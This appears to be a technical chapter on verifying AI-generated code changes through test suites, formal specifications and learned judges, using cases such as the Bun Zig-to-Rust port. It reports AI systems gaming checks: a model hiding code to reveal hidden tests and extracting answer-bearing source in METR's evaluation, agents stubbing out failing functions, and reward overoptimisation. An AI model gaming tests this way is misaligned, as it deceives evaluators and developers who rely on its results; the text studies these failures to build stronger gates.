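A newer model shows how much cheating can distort a measurement. In June 2026, METR (2026) estimated the *time horizon* of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that the model completes half the time. The model exploited bugs in the test environment and broke the rules of tasks more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same agent software. In one task, it hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code containing the expected answer. The estimate depends on how METR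 counts such attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR considers none of the three figures robust. The runs were the same in every case, so the 24-fold difference between the first and last rows comes entirely from what the evaluator accepted. Even the lowest estimate counts undetected cheating as success. OpenAI had to approve the report before publication, but METR writes that the review did not change its conclusions.

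### Porting Bun from Zig to Rust

A test suite is a much stronger gate when a working program already defines the right behaviour. Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser, had 535,496 lines of code in the language Zig and a long list of memory bugs. Many of those bugs cannot occur in ordinary Rust, because the Rust compiler rejects the code that causes them. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how up to 64 copies of Claude at a time translated the whole project in 11 days. Sumner created Bun and works at Anthropic, which makes Claude and owns Bun, so his account is not independent.

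The test suite is written in TypeScript and tests Bun from outside, so the same tests could check both versions. On Debian Linux, it contained 60,624 tests that made about 1.39 million comparisons. For each change, two other copies of Claude checked for errors. They saw the change but not the reasoning of the copy that wrote it. For example, they caught code that compiled but freed memory that another library was still using.

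For most of the 11 days, no correctness gate checked the agents' work. When they finished the first translation, none of it worked, and fixing its internal structure exposed about 16,000 compiler errors. The agents had been told to get every part to compile, and they replaced functions that had errors with empty placeholders until Sumner changed the reviewers' instructions. Like STOKE's working copy, these intermediate versions belong to the proposer. The only candidate was the version that passed the suite on all six platforms. Before merging it, Sumner confirmed that the tests were actually running, and he reports that no tests were skipped or deleted.

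By July 2026, the team had found and fixed 19 faults that the port introduced. Sumner describes four:

| In Zig | In Rust | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| An assertion always runs the code inside it | Release builds remove the assertion and the code inside it | Live updating broke in some web projects, but worked in debug builds |
| A conversion ignores a leftover odd byte | The equivalent conversion stops the program | Reading certain text data crashed Bun |
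| Storage blocks hold 2,048 long file names | The agents left a placeholder value of 64 | The limit fell from 8.4 million names to 270,272, and real projects reached it |
| Colour codes take effect before text is inserted | Colour codes take effect afterwards | A package name gained an extra letter on screen |

Most of the 19 came from code that reads the same in both languages but behaves differently. The reviewing agents and Sumner compared the two versions side by side, a method that is worst at catching this kind of fault. No test of a debug build could have found the assertion fault, so the gate must test the build that users receive.

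Some faults do not change any output that the tests compare. Two days after the merge, *Bun Rust Rewrite* (2026) summarised a public report that one function let ordinary Rust code keep a reference to memory that was no longer valid. Such code may work for years and then fail after a compiler update. Miri, a tool that runs Rust code and checks for violations of the language's memory rules, can detect this kind of fault, and the Bun team now runs it on a growing part of the code.

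The port has worked well in use so far. Anthropic's Claude Code has run on it since June, and Sumner reports that hardly anyone noticed. The company Prisma put the Rust version into production on its hosting service and found that it behaved better than the stable release, but warned that the unsafe code still needed auditing. The 19 faults are only those that people had found by July. They are few for a million new lines, but they show that a port can pass every test in the suite and still behave differently from the original.

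### New features have no reference

The tests for a port can cover every behaviour because the old program defines what is correct. A new feature changes what the program should do, so the old version is a reference only for the behaviours that should stay the same, and someone has to decide what the rest should be.

Suppose the developers want to add an option to the save function that keeps both files when a name is already taken. The second file could be called "Report (1).txt" or "Report copy.txt", and nothing in the old program favours either. A test that requires "Report (1).txt" would reject a reasonable alternative, which is the fault OpenAI found in more than a third of the audited problems. A looser test that only counts the files would accept a version that swaps their contents. The developers can avoid both faults by choosing the name, stating it in the request and testing for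 it, or by testing only that the contents of both files are kept under different names.

Having the agent write the tests does not remove this decision. If the agent has misunderstood the request, its tests will probably contain the same mistake as its code, and the suite will pass. A loop can therefore port, restructure or speed up existing code with less supervision than it needs to add features.

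### Ways to strengthen the suite

*Differential testing*, the method behind the GPU kernel tests, runs the candidate and the reference on the same inputs and compares their outputs, so nobody has to write down the right answers. For the save function, a generator could create thousands of random folders and requests. The correct fix would behave differently from the original only when two names differ in capitalisation, which is the change the user asked for. The version without the check would also behave differently when the names are identical. A developer can approve the capitalisation differences and have the gate reject all others.

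This method would have suited much of the Bun port. Random byte strings would probably have exposed the fault with the odd byte, because the old version returned text and the new one crashed. Requiring identical outputs would have been too strict, though, because the new release fixes 128 bugs that are still present in the old one, and each fix makes the two versions behave differently. The method also needs repeatable outputs, so developers have to remove dates, random numbers and other values that change between runs before comparing.

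In *property-based testing*, a developer states a rule that should hold for every input, and a program generates inputs to try to break it, so no reference is needed. One rule for the save function is that a call without permission to overwrite never changes an existing file. With random names of eight letters and ten files in the folder, a new name matches an existing one about once in 20 billion attempts, so the faulty version would pass. If the generator draws from only 20 names, half of the attempts match an existing file and the test fails almost at once. A function that never saves anything also obeys this rule, so the suite needs a second rule that a permitted save stores the new contents.

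*Fuzzing* often checks only that the program does not crash. After the merge, the Bun team began fuzzing every part of Bun that reads structured text, such as JavaScript and CSS. About 100 billion runs led to around 15 fixes. Sumner does not separate faults introduced by the port from older ones.

*Mutation testing* finds gaps in a test suite by changing lines of code and checking whether any test fails. The planted faults that help estimate a gate's error rate also show where to add tests. For example, the three tests still pass after the name check is deleted from the correct save function. A developer who sees this can add the missing test before any agent proposes the deletion. Mutation testing can also reveal lines that the tests run but do not check.

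A loop can also add to the suite as it runs. In *WebWorld*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) built a loop that repairs web pages. A model that can read images proposes an improvement, and the loop turns it into a specific test consisting of a series of clicks or key presses and the expected result. A real browser carries out the actions. The loop accepts a repair only if the new behaviour works and every behaviour verified in earlier rounds still does. It then adds the new behaviour to the suite, so that it can reject a later repair that breaks a button an earlier one fixed.

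Wu and colleagues compared acceptance rules by training the same small model on equal numbers of repairs selected under each rule, and then testing the pages it wrote. Scores are on a scale with a baseline of 44.5, from a model trained on unfiltered pages:

| Acceptance rule | Gain over baseline |
|---|---|
| No evidence from the browser required | 0.4 |
| New behaviour must work, but old behaviours may break | 1.5 |
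| Model's judgement only | 3.5 |
| Higher score required | 3.6 |
| New behaviour and all verified behaviours must work | 4.8 |

Dropping the requirement to preserve old behaviours removed more than two-thirds of the gain. This evidence is indirect because it measures how useful the accepted repairs were as training material rather than how many were correct. Each result also comes from a single training run. The requirement protects only behaviours that some earlier round tested. In the save example, the loop would have protected the refusal to overwrite only if an earlier round had verified it.

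### The cost of human review

Human review can catch some of what these methods miss, but it is slow. At 400 lines an hour, one person would need about 315 eight-hour days to read the 1,009,272 lines the Bun port added. Sumner instead read samples of the code, checked that the reviewing agents were catching real discrepancies, and changed the process when they were not.

Establishing whether even a small change is right can take several people. OpenAI's first audit required at least 828 reviews for 138 problems, and the second about 1,430 for the 286 flagged tasks. *Automatic Repair of Real Bugs* (2015) had only one analyst judge each repair program's patch by hand because the work was so tedious. METR's maintainers turned down about a third of the human patches that their projects had accepted, so human review also makes the gate reject more correct changes.

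If a loop promotes 50 changes a day and each takes 20 minutes to review, reviewers need almost 17 hours a day. Developers can reduce this by approving expected behaviours instead of code. They would review new tests, changes to existing tests and any group of differences from the reference, and the loop would promote all other changes without waiting for review. This approach is only as reliable as the tests' coverage of what users depend on, so reviewers should still check a sample of the automatically promoted changes.

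## Writing specifications that let a proof gate software

A test suite records a program's expected behaviour one input at a time. A *formal specification* is a logical formula that describes this behaviour for all inputs, and a proof checker can confirm that the code always satisfies it. This gate needs no reference program, so it can also cover new features. But someone has to write the formula, and if they write it carelessly, a useless program may satisfy it.

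### How code and specification fit together

A function's specification usually has two parts. The *precondition* describes the inputs that callers may supply, and the *postcondition* describes which outputs are correct for each input.

Dafny, a language designed for verification, puts both parts beside the code, after the keywords `requires` and `ensures`. Its verifier turns the code and the specification into formulas for an SMT solver. Loops also need a *loop invariant*, a statement that holds before the first pass and that every pass preserves. It serves the same purpose as the inductive invariant of a circuit. For a sort that inserts one number at a time, the invariant is that the numbers inserted so far are in order and are exactly the ones taken from the input.

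Verus applies the same method to Rust. *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) suggests one reason why language models do worse with Verus than with Dafny. Dafny's integers have no upper limit, but Verus programs use machine integers, so the proof must also rule out overflow.

In Lean, the programmer defines a function, then separately states a theorem that the function meets the specification and proves it with commands called tactics.

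All these languages let a programmer leave a gap in a proof and come back to it. In Lean the placeholder is "sorry", and in Dafny and Verus "assume(false)" has a similar effect. A gate has to reject both, because a model could use them to "prove" anything. Bursuc and colleagues also used a program to insert the model's code and proof into a file that already contained the specification, so the model couldn't replace a difficult postcondition with "true".

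### A sorting function that returns nothing

Here is a sorting function in Dafny, with a specification that requires only an ordered result:

```
method Sort(a: seq<int>) returns (b: seq<int>)
  ensures forall i, j :: 0 <= i < j < |b| ==> b[i] <= b[j]
{
  b := [];
}
```

The "ensures" line requires each number in the output b to be no larger than any number after it. The function ignores its input and returns an empty list. Dafny accepts it because an empty list has no numbers out of order. A loop that scored programs on speed or length would promote this version over every real sorting function.

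Some obvious repairs are still too weak. For the input 3, 1, 3:

| Output | In order | Same length as input | Same set of values | Permutation of input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty list | Yes | No | No | No |
| 0, 0, 0 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| 1, 1, 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| 1, 3, 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The specification must also require the output to be a permutation of the input, meaning it contains the same numbers, each the same number of times. In Dafny this takes one more line, `ensures multiset(b) == multiset(a)`. Together, the two lines leave only one correct output for each input, and Dafny now rejects the empty list.

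In the example, whether the code meets the specification is a separate question from whether the specification describes what people want. A verifier can answer the first question, provided that it finishes and has no bugs of its own. No program can settle the second, because a program could only compare the specification with another formal description of what people want, which might also be wrong.

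### How well models prove code against a given specification

Bursuc and colleagues use *vericoding* to mean writing code along with a proof that it meets a formal specification. They tested nine models on more than 2,000 tasks in each language, with five attempts on most tasks.

| Language | Solved by at least one of nine models | Solved by the best single model |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 82% | 67.5% (Claude Opus 4.1) |
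| Verus | 44% | 30.9% (GPT-5) |
| Lean | 27% | 17.9% (GPT-5) |

The tasks differed across the three languages, so scores could not be compared directly. *AlgoVeri* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues) gives each of 77 classical algorithms the same specification in all three.

The table dates from September 2025, and scores for proofs about existing code have since risen sharply. *Verina* (2025) introduced VERINA, a set of 189 Lean tasks that each include a description, code, a specification and tests. Ye (2026) reports in *VERINA* that OpenAI's o3 succeeded in only 4.9% of its proofs, with one attempt per task. In December 2025, Harmonic's prover, Aristotle, settled 183 of the 189 tasks. The prover in *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (October 2026) settled all of them.

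*Aristotle achieves SOTA 96.8% proof generation on VERINA* (Shanker, 2025) breaks Harmonic's total of settled tasks down into 160 proofs and 23 counterexamples. Each counterexample shows that a program does not meet its specification, so at least 12% of the tasks in this hand-checked collection contained a mistake in the program or the specification.

Other results vary with the task:

- **Writing the code as well as the proof.** The best score on VERINA in *P³* (2026) is 74.6%, with Claude Opus 4.7.
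- **CLEVER.** This benchmark has 161 Lean problems adapted from a well-known set of Python exercises. According to *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (2026), a specialised prover reached 54.0% on the proofs alone, working from code that people had already checked.
- **VeriSoftBench.** In *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification* (2026), several agents solved all 100 tasks in a subset of this benchmark, given repeated attempts.
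- **Competition problems.** *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* also turned programming-contest problems into Lean tasks. The prover that settled all of VERINA proved only 1,054 of a sample of 2,000.

A loop can work with success rates like these, since a failed proof only eliminates one candidate. The larger worry is that a proof can let through an impractical program. *P³* notes that agents sometimes meet a specification with an algorithm that takes exponential time. For example, a program that tries every order of a list until it finds a sorted one satisfies both conditions on the sorting function. A list of 20 different numbers has 2.4 × 10^18 orders, which would take up to 77 years to try at a billion per second. In a loop that scores running time, such a program would pass the gate but would not be promoted over a faster one.

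### How well models write specifications

*Verus-SpecGym* (2026) calls a specification faithful if it allows exactly the behaviour the informal request allows. The gate is unsound if the specification allows too much, as with the empty list, and incomplete if it allows too little.

Mistakes in preconditions are easy to miss. Suppose a booking program's precondition requires in one place that every booking starts before it ends and, because of a typo, requires in another that it ends before it starts. No input meets both conditions, so the postcondition never applies and the verifier accepts any program. Such a specification is called *vacuous*. The builder of a gate can detect this by using a solver to look for an input that satisfies the precondition.

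People usually test a specification with examples. The specification should accept known correct outputs and reject wrong ones, and its precondition should reject invalid inputs. The published *Verina* dataset includes a file of inputs to reject for each task. o3 wrote sound and complete specifications for 52.3% of tasks and correct code for 72.6%. o3 dates from early 2025, so newer models may do better.

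The choice of examples matters as much here as in a test suite. A sorting specification that requires the output to be in order, with the same length and set of values as the input, wrongly allows 1, 1, 3 as the result of sorting 3, 1, 3. Only a test list with a repeated number can reveal this gap, because when all the numbers are distinct, the three conditions allow only the correct output.

A stricter test is to prove the new specification equivalent to a trusted one. *Self-Spec Verifiable Code Generation* (2026) lists this proof as a separate stage in CLEVER. It covers every input, but a new project has no trusted specification to compare with.

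Looser measures can give partial credit to a specification that accepts wrong outputs. *Beyond Type-checking* (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol's specifications for VERINA and CLEVER and, among other measures, scored their logical parts with F1. F1 combines the share of written conditions that are correct with the share of required conditions that are present. If order and permutation count as one condition each, a sorting specification that includes only order scores 0.67, although it accepts the empty list as the output for any input.

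Bursuc and colleagues used models to translate many specifications from one language to another. Roughly 9% of the successful solutions they inspected by hand had specifications that were too weak, and another 15% had poorly translated ones, so about a quarter of these proved programs met a specification that differed from the intended one. Weak specifications are easier to satisfy, so they are probably more common among successes than in the benchmark as a whole. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) reran part of the benchmark with newer models and excluded six of the benchmark's nine Lean sources because of their specifications.

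As with tests, a model that writes both the specification and the code may make the same mistake in both. A builder can reduce this risk by having a person approve the specification before the loop starts, and by asking a model for the most trivial program that satisfies it. Bursuc and colleagues found that models gave trivial solutions when the specification allowed them, and a person can see that a program returning an empty list is useless faster than they can spot a missing condition in the specification.

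### SEVerA: a contract for every model call

Some programs call a language model while they run, and nobody can prove much about what a model will output. Banerjee, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SEVerA*, get around this by proving things about the code that surrounds the model. Their system writes and improves *agents*, here meaning programs that call models and other tools. The user supplies a specification that every agent must meet, and a score to maximise. The loop then works in four steps:

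1. **Write a contract for each model call.** A planner, itself a language model, decides what model calls the agent will need. It gives each one a precondition and a postcondition, a small program that builds the prompt, and a fallback program that uses no model. Dafny must prove that the fallback meets the contract.
2. **Wrap the call.** At run time, the wrapper checks the model's output against the contract. If the output fails, the wrapper tells the model which conditions it broke and asks again, up to five times in total. This is *rejection sampling* with feedback. If all five outputs fail, the fallback supplies the result.
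3. **Prove the agent.** The planner writes the agent in Dafny, using only wrapped calls. The verifier relies on the contracts and ignores how the models work, so the proof holds for every possible setting of their parameters.
4. **Tune the models.** Training can now adjust the parameters to raise the score and to make the fallback less necessary. It cannot invalidate the proof.

The loop keeps the verified agents, shows the planner where the best one scored poorly, and repeats the process up to ten times.

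One of the tasks is to recover a formula from noisy data. In Banerjee and colleagues' example, the true formula for positive x is √(1.23x). The user knows only that the answer is at least x^0.8 for x between 0 and 1, and at least √x for larger x. A small neural network chooses numbers for the formula. Its contract requires each number to lie between two limits, and its fallback replaces any number outside them with the nearer limit.

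The planner first proposed ax + b, with a and b between 0 and 1. The verifier rejected it because a = b = 0 gives 0 everywhere. The planner then proposed a·x^d, with a between 1 and 1.5 and d between 0.5 and 0.8. When x is below 1, a smaller exponent gives a larger result, so x^d is at least x^0.8. When x is above 1, x^d is at least x^0.5, which is √x. Multiplying by a cannot reduce these values, since a is at least 1. Every permitted choice of a and d therefore meets the specification, so tuning could select the best values without breaking it. The tuned values were a = 1.11 and d = 0.503, close to the true values of 1.109 and 0.5.

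On the other tasks, SEVerA scored higher than earlier methods and than a version of itself without the specification. It broke no specification in any test.

| Task | What the specification requires | Earlier method | Without specification (share of violations) | SEVerA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotating programs, HumanEvalDafny | Only annotations change | 86.9% | 84.8% (5.1%) | 97.0% |
| Annotating programs, DafnyBench | Only annotations change | 81.6% | 79.2% (7.9%) | 89.1% |
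| Retail customer service | Each action follows company policy | 42.2% | 49.4% (10.3%) | 53.6% |
| Airline customer service | Each action follows company policy | 39.4% | 44.7% (25.5%) | 52.6% |
| Turning word problems into formulas | The formula follows a grammar | 44.7% | Not reported | 66.0% |

In the annotation tasks, the agent adds loop invariants and similar hints so that Dafny can verify an existing program. Without the specification, the agent can cheat by changing the program, for example by giving a variable a different starting value.

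Some of the differences are small. The airline test used fewer than 40 conversations, so the specification accounts for about three more successes. Banerjee and colleagues did not tune the model for the annotation and customer-service tests. On the word problems, where they did, the score rose from 53.2% to 66.0% with no violations.

The specifications cover the form of an answer or whether an action is allowed, but not whether the answer is right or the customer gets help. The airline agent never broke the policy, yet it failed to resolve nearly half of the requests. In 21.6% of cases the fallback produced the final output, and the fallback alone would have resolved only 5.4% of requests. The contracts also do not limit running time or the number of model calls. The guarantee depends on the programs that check policy and compare code, stated assumptions about library functions, and the tool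 that translates Dafny into Python.

### What resists specification

Many requirements are hard to write as formulas, and some are hard to write down at all. Suppose a phone's contact list uses the verified sorting function.

One difficulty is that no formula directly expresses a usability goal such as making names easy to find. If the function compares characters by their numeric codes, "Zoe" comes before "adam", because capital letters have lower codes. The list meets the specification, but people can't easily find their friends in it. Once someone notices the problem, a developer can specify alphabetical order that ignores capitalization.

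People also leave expectations unstated because they take them for granted. Someone who sorts contacts by name and then by city expects people in the same city to stay in order of name, but a sorting function can meet both conditions and still shuffle them. This didn't matter for plain numbers, since equal numbers are interchangeable. The same specification became too weak when the data changed from numbers to contacts.

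Requirements change too. If the designers decide to show favourite contacts first, every correct version of the new feature will fail the old specification. The loop records only that all its candidates fail, which doesn't show that the specification is out of date.

Outside services are harder still, because the proof has to assume how they behave. Banerjee and colleagues assume that library functions always finish and have no side effects. A payment service may violate both assumptions. If it charges a card but its reply gets lost, a program that tries again may charge the customer twice. A specification can require every repeated request to carry the same identification number, but this prevents the second charge only if the service recognises the number. A proof about the program cannot establish that it does.

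### Partial specifications

A specification does not have to be complete to be useful as a gate. Banerjee and colleagues use theirs for the minimum that must hold on every input, and leave the rest to the score. The worst errors often break simple rules that stay the same when the product changes. For a banking program, these might be:

- **Memory safety:** the program never reads or writes outside the memory it owns.
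- **Access rules:** only an account's owner can move money out of it.
- **Data invariants:** a transfer leaves the total of all balances unchanged, and no balance falls below zero.

A loop can redesign the screens, rename the menus and speed up the database while a proof ensures these rules hold for every input. Tests and human review can then focus on whatever the rules don't cover.

Partial specifications have two main gaps. First, a transfer function that does nothing obeys every rule on the list, so the gate also needs tests that the program does its job. Second, the rules miss errors that developers didn't anticipate. For example, a transfer to the wrong person can keep the total unchanged, leave no balance below zero and come from the account's owner. Developers can prevent this by adding a rule that the money must reach the account named in the request.

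The rules also protect only the code the proof covers. If another part of the program can write to the balances directly, it can break the invariant without calling the verified function. Developers therefore need to route every change to the balances through verified code and have the gate reject candidates that bypass it.

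## Using a learned judge as the gate

A *learned judge* is a gate whose verdict comes from a trained model. The model may be a general language model with written instructions or a *reward model*, which developers train on examples of human preferences to score outputs. Builders usually use a language model to judge qualities that nobody can write a formula for, such as whether a compiler's error messages are clear, whether code is easy to read or whether a report matches its evidence. They may also use a model when a stronger check, such as expert review, is too slow or expensive to run on every candidate.

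### How a judge differs from a fixed check

A learned judge's gaps are harder to find than a test suite's. A developer can read the tests and work out what they leave unchecked, but cannot do this with a judge, whose criteria are spread over billions of parameters. The judge also takes the candidate's code as input, so a confident comment can change the verdict without changing what the program does.

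A learned judge's verdicts may not be repeatable. *Veritas* audits the judge for MCP-Atlas, a benchmark in which a single model compares agents' answers with lists of facts. When the judge scored the same input twice, at the setting meant to remove randomness, its verdict changed on 72 of 500 tasks. It also rejected a correct paraphrase on 47 tasks. Its instructions allow numbers to be off by up to 5%, a rule that a one-line program could apply without error, yet it rejected numbers that were 4% off on 100 tasks and accepted numbers that were 6% off on 40.

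Selection makes a judge's errors more damaging. Suppose the judge's score is a candidate's true quality plus an independent error, and both follow bell curves of the same width. On average, half of the top candidate's apparent advantage is then error, so quality improves only half as much as the score suggests. The outcome is worse if the proposer can exploit a pattern in the judge's errors. For example, if a judge of error messages slightly prefers longer ones, the loop can lengthen them on every turn until users no longer want to read them.

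### When the learned reward rises and quality falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this effect while training language models. They used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human judges so they could measure true quality throughout. As training raised the learned reward, the gold reward rose at first and then fell. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines *overoptimisation* as the stage in which raising the learned reward lowers the true one.

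*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) gives the formula that Gao and colleagues fitted:

gain in true reward = d × (a − b ln d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence, which measures how far the trained model's outputs have moved from the original model's. The constants a and b depend on the reward model's size and training data. The gain peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1) and falls back to zero at about 2.7 times that value. Beyond that point, the trained model is worse than the one it started from. The learned reward keeps rising, so it can't be used to decide when to stop training.

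The 2024 paper found that the same formula fits methods that train on preferences directly, without a separate reward model. Smaller models relied more on simple features such as length, but correcting for length did not remove the overoptimisation. Fixing one known bias in a judge may therefore not be enough to prevent it. These experiments changed a model's parameters rather than a program's code, so the formula may not carry over to a correctness-gated loop. However, any loop that selects on a judge's score is open to overoptimisation.

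### The ceiling on repeated attempts

A proposer can get past an imperfect gate by submitting more candidates, without learning anything about the gate. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan showed in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) that this limits how much repeated attempts can achieve.

If 30% of attempts at a task are correct, and the gate accepts 90% of correct attempts and 10% of wrong ones, then each attempt has a 27% chance of being correct and accepted, and a 7% chance of being wrong and accepted. The first accepted attempt is therefore correct with probability 27/34, or 79%, no matter how many attempts came before it.

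| Attempts allowed | Correct result with this gate | Correct result if the gate accepted no wrong attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 27% |
| 5 | 69% | 79% |
| 20 | 79% | 99.8% |
| Unlimited | 79% | 100% |

Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, derives the general formula. For N attempts, the chance of a correct result is

(c / s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N),

where c is the chance that an attempt is both correct and accepted, and s is the chance that it is accepted at all. The ceiling, c/s, is the share of accepted candidates that are correct. It depends on how often the proposer is right as well as on the gate's error rates.

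The ceiling is much lower on hard tasks. If only 1% of attempts are correct, at most 8% of the attempts the same gate accepts will be correct. A loop that retries until something passes spends most of its attempts on the hardest tasks, where an accepted attempt is least likely to be correct.

Stroebl and colleagues tested the argument on two sets of short Python problems, HumanEval and MBPP. They used the original unit tests as the gate and much larger test suites to check which accepted programs were correct. Accepted programs from weaker models were wrong more often. For some models, accepted programs were correct less often than a single unchecked attempt by GPT-4o, so no number of retries could match GPT-4o's accuracy. Most of the effect came from problems with poor tests.

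Stroebl and colleagues assigned a penalty to each wrong acceptance. Even when computing was free, the best number of attempts was often below ten, and for a weak model with a high penalty it could be zero. The wrong programs that passed also followed naming and commenting conventions less well than the correct ones.

### Measuring what a judge misses

Measuring a judge's false acceptance rate requires a source of truth the judge cannot access. Rajput and colleagues used mathematics problems with known answers. A small "student" model attempted each problem, and the judge received the problem and the student's reasoning but not the known answer. A separate program compared the student's final answer with the known one. The researchers used that comparison only for measurement, not to accept answers or train the student.

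When GPT-4o mini was the judge, it accepted 12% of the wrong answers from a student model with 0.5 billion parameters and 55% of those from one with 14 billion. The differences between students with 7 to 32 billion parameters were within statistical noise. Rajput and colleagues attribute the rise to stronger students making subtler mistakes.

This finding seems to conflict with Stroebl and colleagues' because the two groups measured different rates. In a hypothetical example, a weak model is wrong 60% of the time and a strong one 5% of the time. The judge accepts 12% of the weak model's wrong answers, 55% of the strong model's, and 95% of all correct answers. About 16% of the weak model's accepted answers are then wrong, compared with 3% of the strong model's. The strong model is still the better proposer, but its error rate is 12 times lower before the gate and only about five times lower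 after it.

Rajput and colleagues also ran a self-improvement loop that delivered the answers the judge accepted, replaced the rejected ones with a larger model's answers, and trained the student on these corrections. The error rate of delivered answers, as measured by the judge, was about 3% in every round, but the true rate ranged from 14% to 32%. With an untrained copy of the student, the true rate stayed near 13%, so the training was making the system worse.

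Statistics based on the judge's verdicts could not reveal this decline. The wrongly accepted answers never reached the training set, so the loop had no direct way to correct them. Rajput and colleagues argue that even if training worked, the loop would stop improving at an error rate of up to roughly the student's initial error rate times the judge's false acceptance rate. In a simulation where that product was 33%, the error levelled off at 25%.

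The loop result comes from a single training run, and another run might decline along a different path, but the gap between 3% and 14% is too large to be sampling noise. The false-acceptance measurements don't have this weakness because they involved no training. All the tasks were mathematics, and the judges were older than today's best models. The authors, who all work for one company, AltSlate Labs, have published their code and data.

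Evidence from code supports part of the result, but the hidden decline of a whole loop has been shown only in mathematics. Iyengar found that false acceptance also rises with the proposer's ability on HumanEval, MBPP and a set of programming-contest problems, after rerunning 80,403 contest programs. For gates that give a score, the rise came from how the acceptance threshold was set, so resetting the threshold for each new proposer may help. Learned judges also accepted faulty code, as did the agents that checked their own work on command-line tasks.

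### Having a model write the check

A loop can use a model's judgement without having the model judge every candidate. In *Veritas*, a coding agent reads a task once and writes a program that judges all the candidates. The agent writes the program before any candidate exists, so no candidate can influence how it is written. The program can check each candidate's result directly, and a person can read the program.

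The agent gets three aids. The first is a list of exactly what the program will be able to inspect, such as a database before and after the attempt. The second is a searchable library of 19,603 rules that task descriptions often omit, from fields such as finance and law. The third is a set of nine short principles, such as rejecting an attempt that only claims success.

Two tasks show how these aids change the program. In a banking task, an attempt had to verify a customer's identity. An ordinary coding agent's program accepted any conversation in which the attempt asked for identity details and the customer supplied a date of birth. Veritas's program checked the database for a verification record, which an attempt cannot create through conversation alone. In the other task, an attempt had to locate damage on a metal plate from ultrasound signals. The ordinary program checked only that the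 answer was a point on the plate, so it passed a placeholder that always returned the centre. Veritas's program simulated damage at three known points, and the placeholder failed at the first.

When every system used the same language model, Veritas's programs agreed best with the official verdicts on all four benchmarks that run code. On the benchmark with the banking task, their agreement score was 0.79, compared with 0.73 for the next best system. A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. On Terminal-Bench, the programs accepted only 45% of the reference solutions and at most 11% of deliberately damaged ones. If half of all candidates were damaged in this way, up to a fifth of the accepted ones would be wrong. Real mistakes may be harder to detect than this mechanical damage.

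The team also ran a loop to improve Veritas itself and kept four of 32 proposed edits. A language model proposed 12 of the 32, including two of the four that were kept. Both were new principles that passed under the loosest acceptance rule, which required only that average agreement improve and no benchmark get worse. Two runs of the same system can differ by 0.04 to 0.08 in agreement, so an edit could pass this rule by luck. The final rule required a statistically significant gain confirmed by a second run, and none of the last seven edits passed. The team has not yet used the generated programs as the gate in another improvement loop.

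### Letting a learned signal only veto

*R2 Flow* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) keeps the learned signal but limits its role. Its agents solve tasks by combining reusable procedures, called skills, from a library that a loop edits. From the task reward, the system learns how much each skill features in high-reward runs and whether using it beats the alternatives. A skill that exploits a flaw in the reward would score well on both measures, so the system does not let either one justify an edit.

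An edit has to go through these steps:

1. The learned measures suggest which skills to examine and which edits to try first.
2. Independent checks, such as unit tests, format checks and whether the code ran, label individual uses of a skill as successes or failures.
3. These labels give upper and lower bounds on the skill's reliability. Only the bounds can make an edit eligible. If few uses have labels, the loop waits for more.
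4. The new library must perform about as well as the old one on a separate set of tasks, in success, reward, cost and speed. Otherwise the loop restores the old library.

If the learned measure of usefulness suggests that a skill helps, the skill stays, even when the checks have found it unreliable. But no value of this measure can make an edit eligible.

With independent labels, 33 of the 37 edits that the loop adopted raised the independently checked score on held-out tasks. When the labels were derived from the reward instead, 25 of 44 edits raised the training reward but lowered the held-out score. Average performance on unfamiliar benchmarks rose from 71.2 to 81.0 over eight rounds with independent labels, but with reward-derived labels it peaked in the third round and then declined.

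The veto rule also works for an ordinary pair of gates. If a test suite accepts 5% of wrong candidates and a judge accepts 30%, requiring both to accept lets through at most 5% of wrong candidates, and only 1.5% if their errors are independent. Letting either accept on its own lets through at least 30%. But under the veto rule, the judge will also block some correct candidates that pass the tests. The rule also requires an executable check, which doesn't exist for some qualities, such as clear wording.

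### What each remedy does to errors and cost

Stronger judges can sharply reduce false acceptances. On harder mathematics problems, Rajput and colleagues found that replacing GPT-4o mini with GPT-4.1 or GPT-5 mini cut the share of wrong answers accepted from 42% to between 5% and 9%. GPT-4.1 also rejected 46% of all answers when only 39% were wrong, so it rejected about 15% of the correct ones. In their system, every rejection triggered a call to an expensive model. In a correctness-gated loop, a rejection only discards one candidate, so a strict judge is more worthwhile. However, the strong judges did well on problems they could largely solve themselves, and a loop whose proposer is already the best available model has no stronger judge to use.

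**Judges from another model family** help only if they make different mistakes. Iyengar reports that a third of wrong answers on one mathematics benchmark fooled at least six of eight judges. If each judge independently accepted half of all wrong answers, only 14% would fool six or more. Models from different companies also tend to do poorly on the same problems. Across one set of mathematics problems, the success rates of Meta's Llama-3-8B and Google's Gemma-7B had a correlation of 0.80.

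The rule for combining verdicts also matters. In the following example, half of all candidates are wrong. The judge accepts a correct candidate 90% of the time. It always rejects half of the wrong candidates and accepts each of the others 70% of the time.

| Rule | Wrong candidates accepted | Correct candidates accepted | Share of accepted candidates that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| One verdict | 35% | 90% | 28% |
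| Majority of very many verdicts | 50% | 100% | 33% |
| Three verdicts, all must accept | 17% | 73% | 19% |

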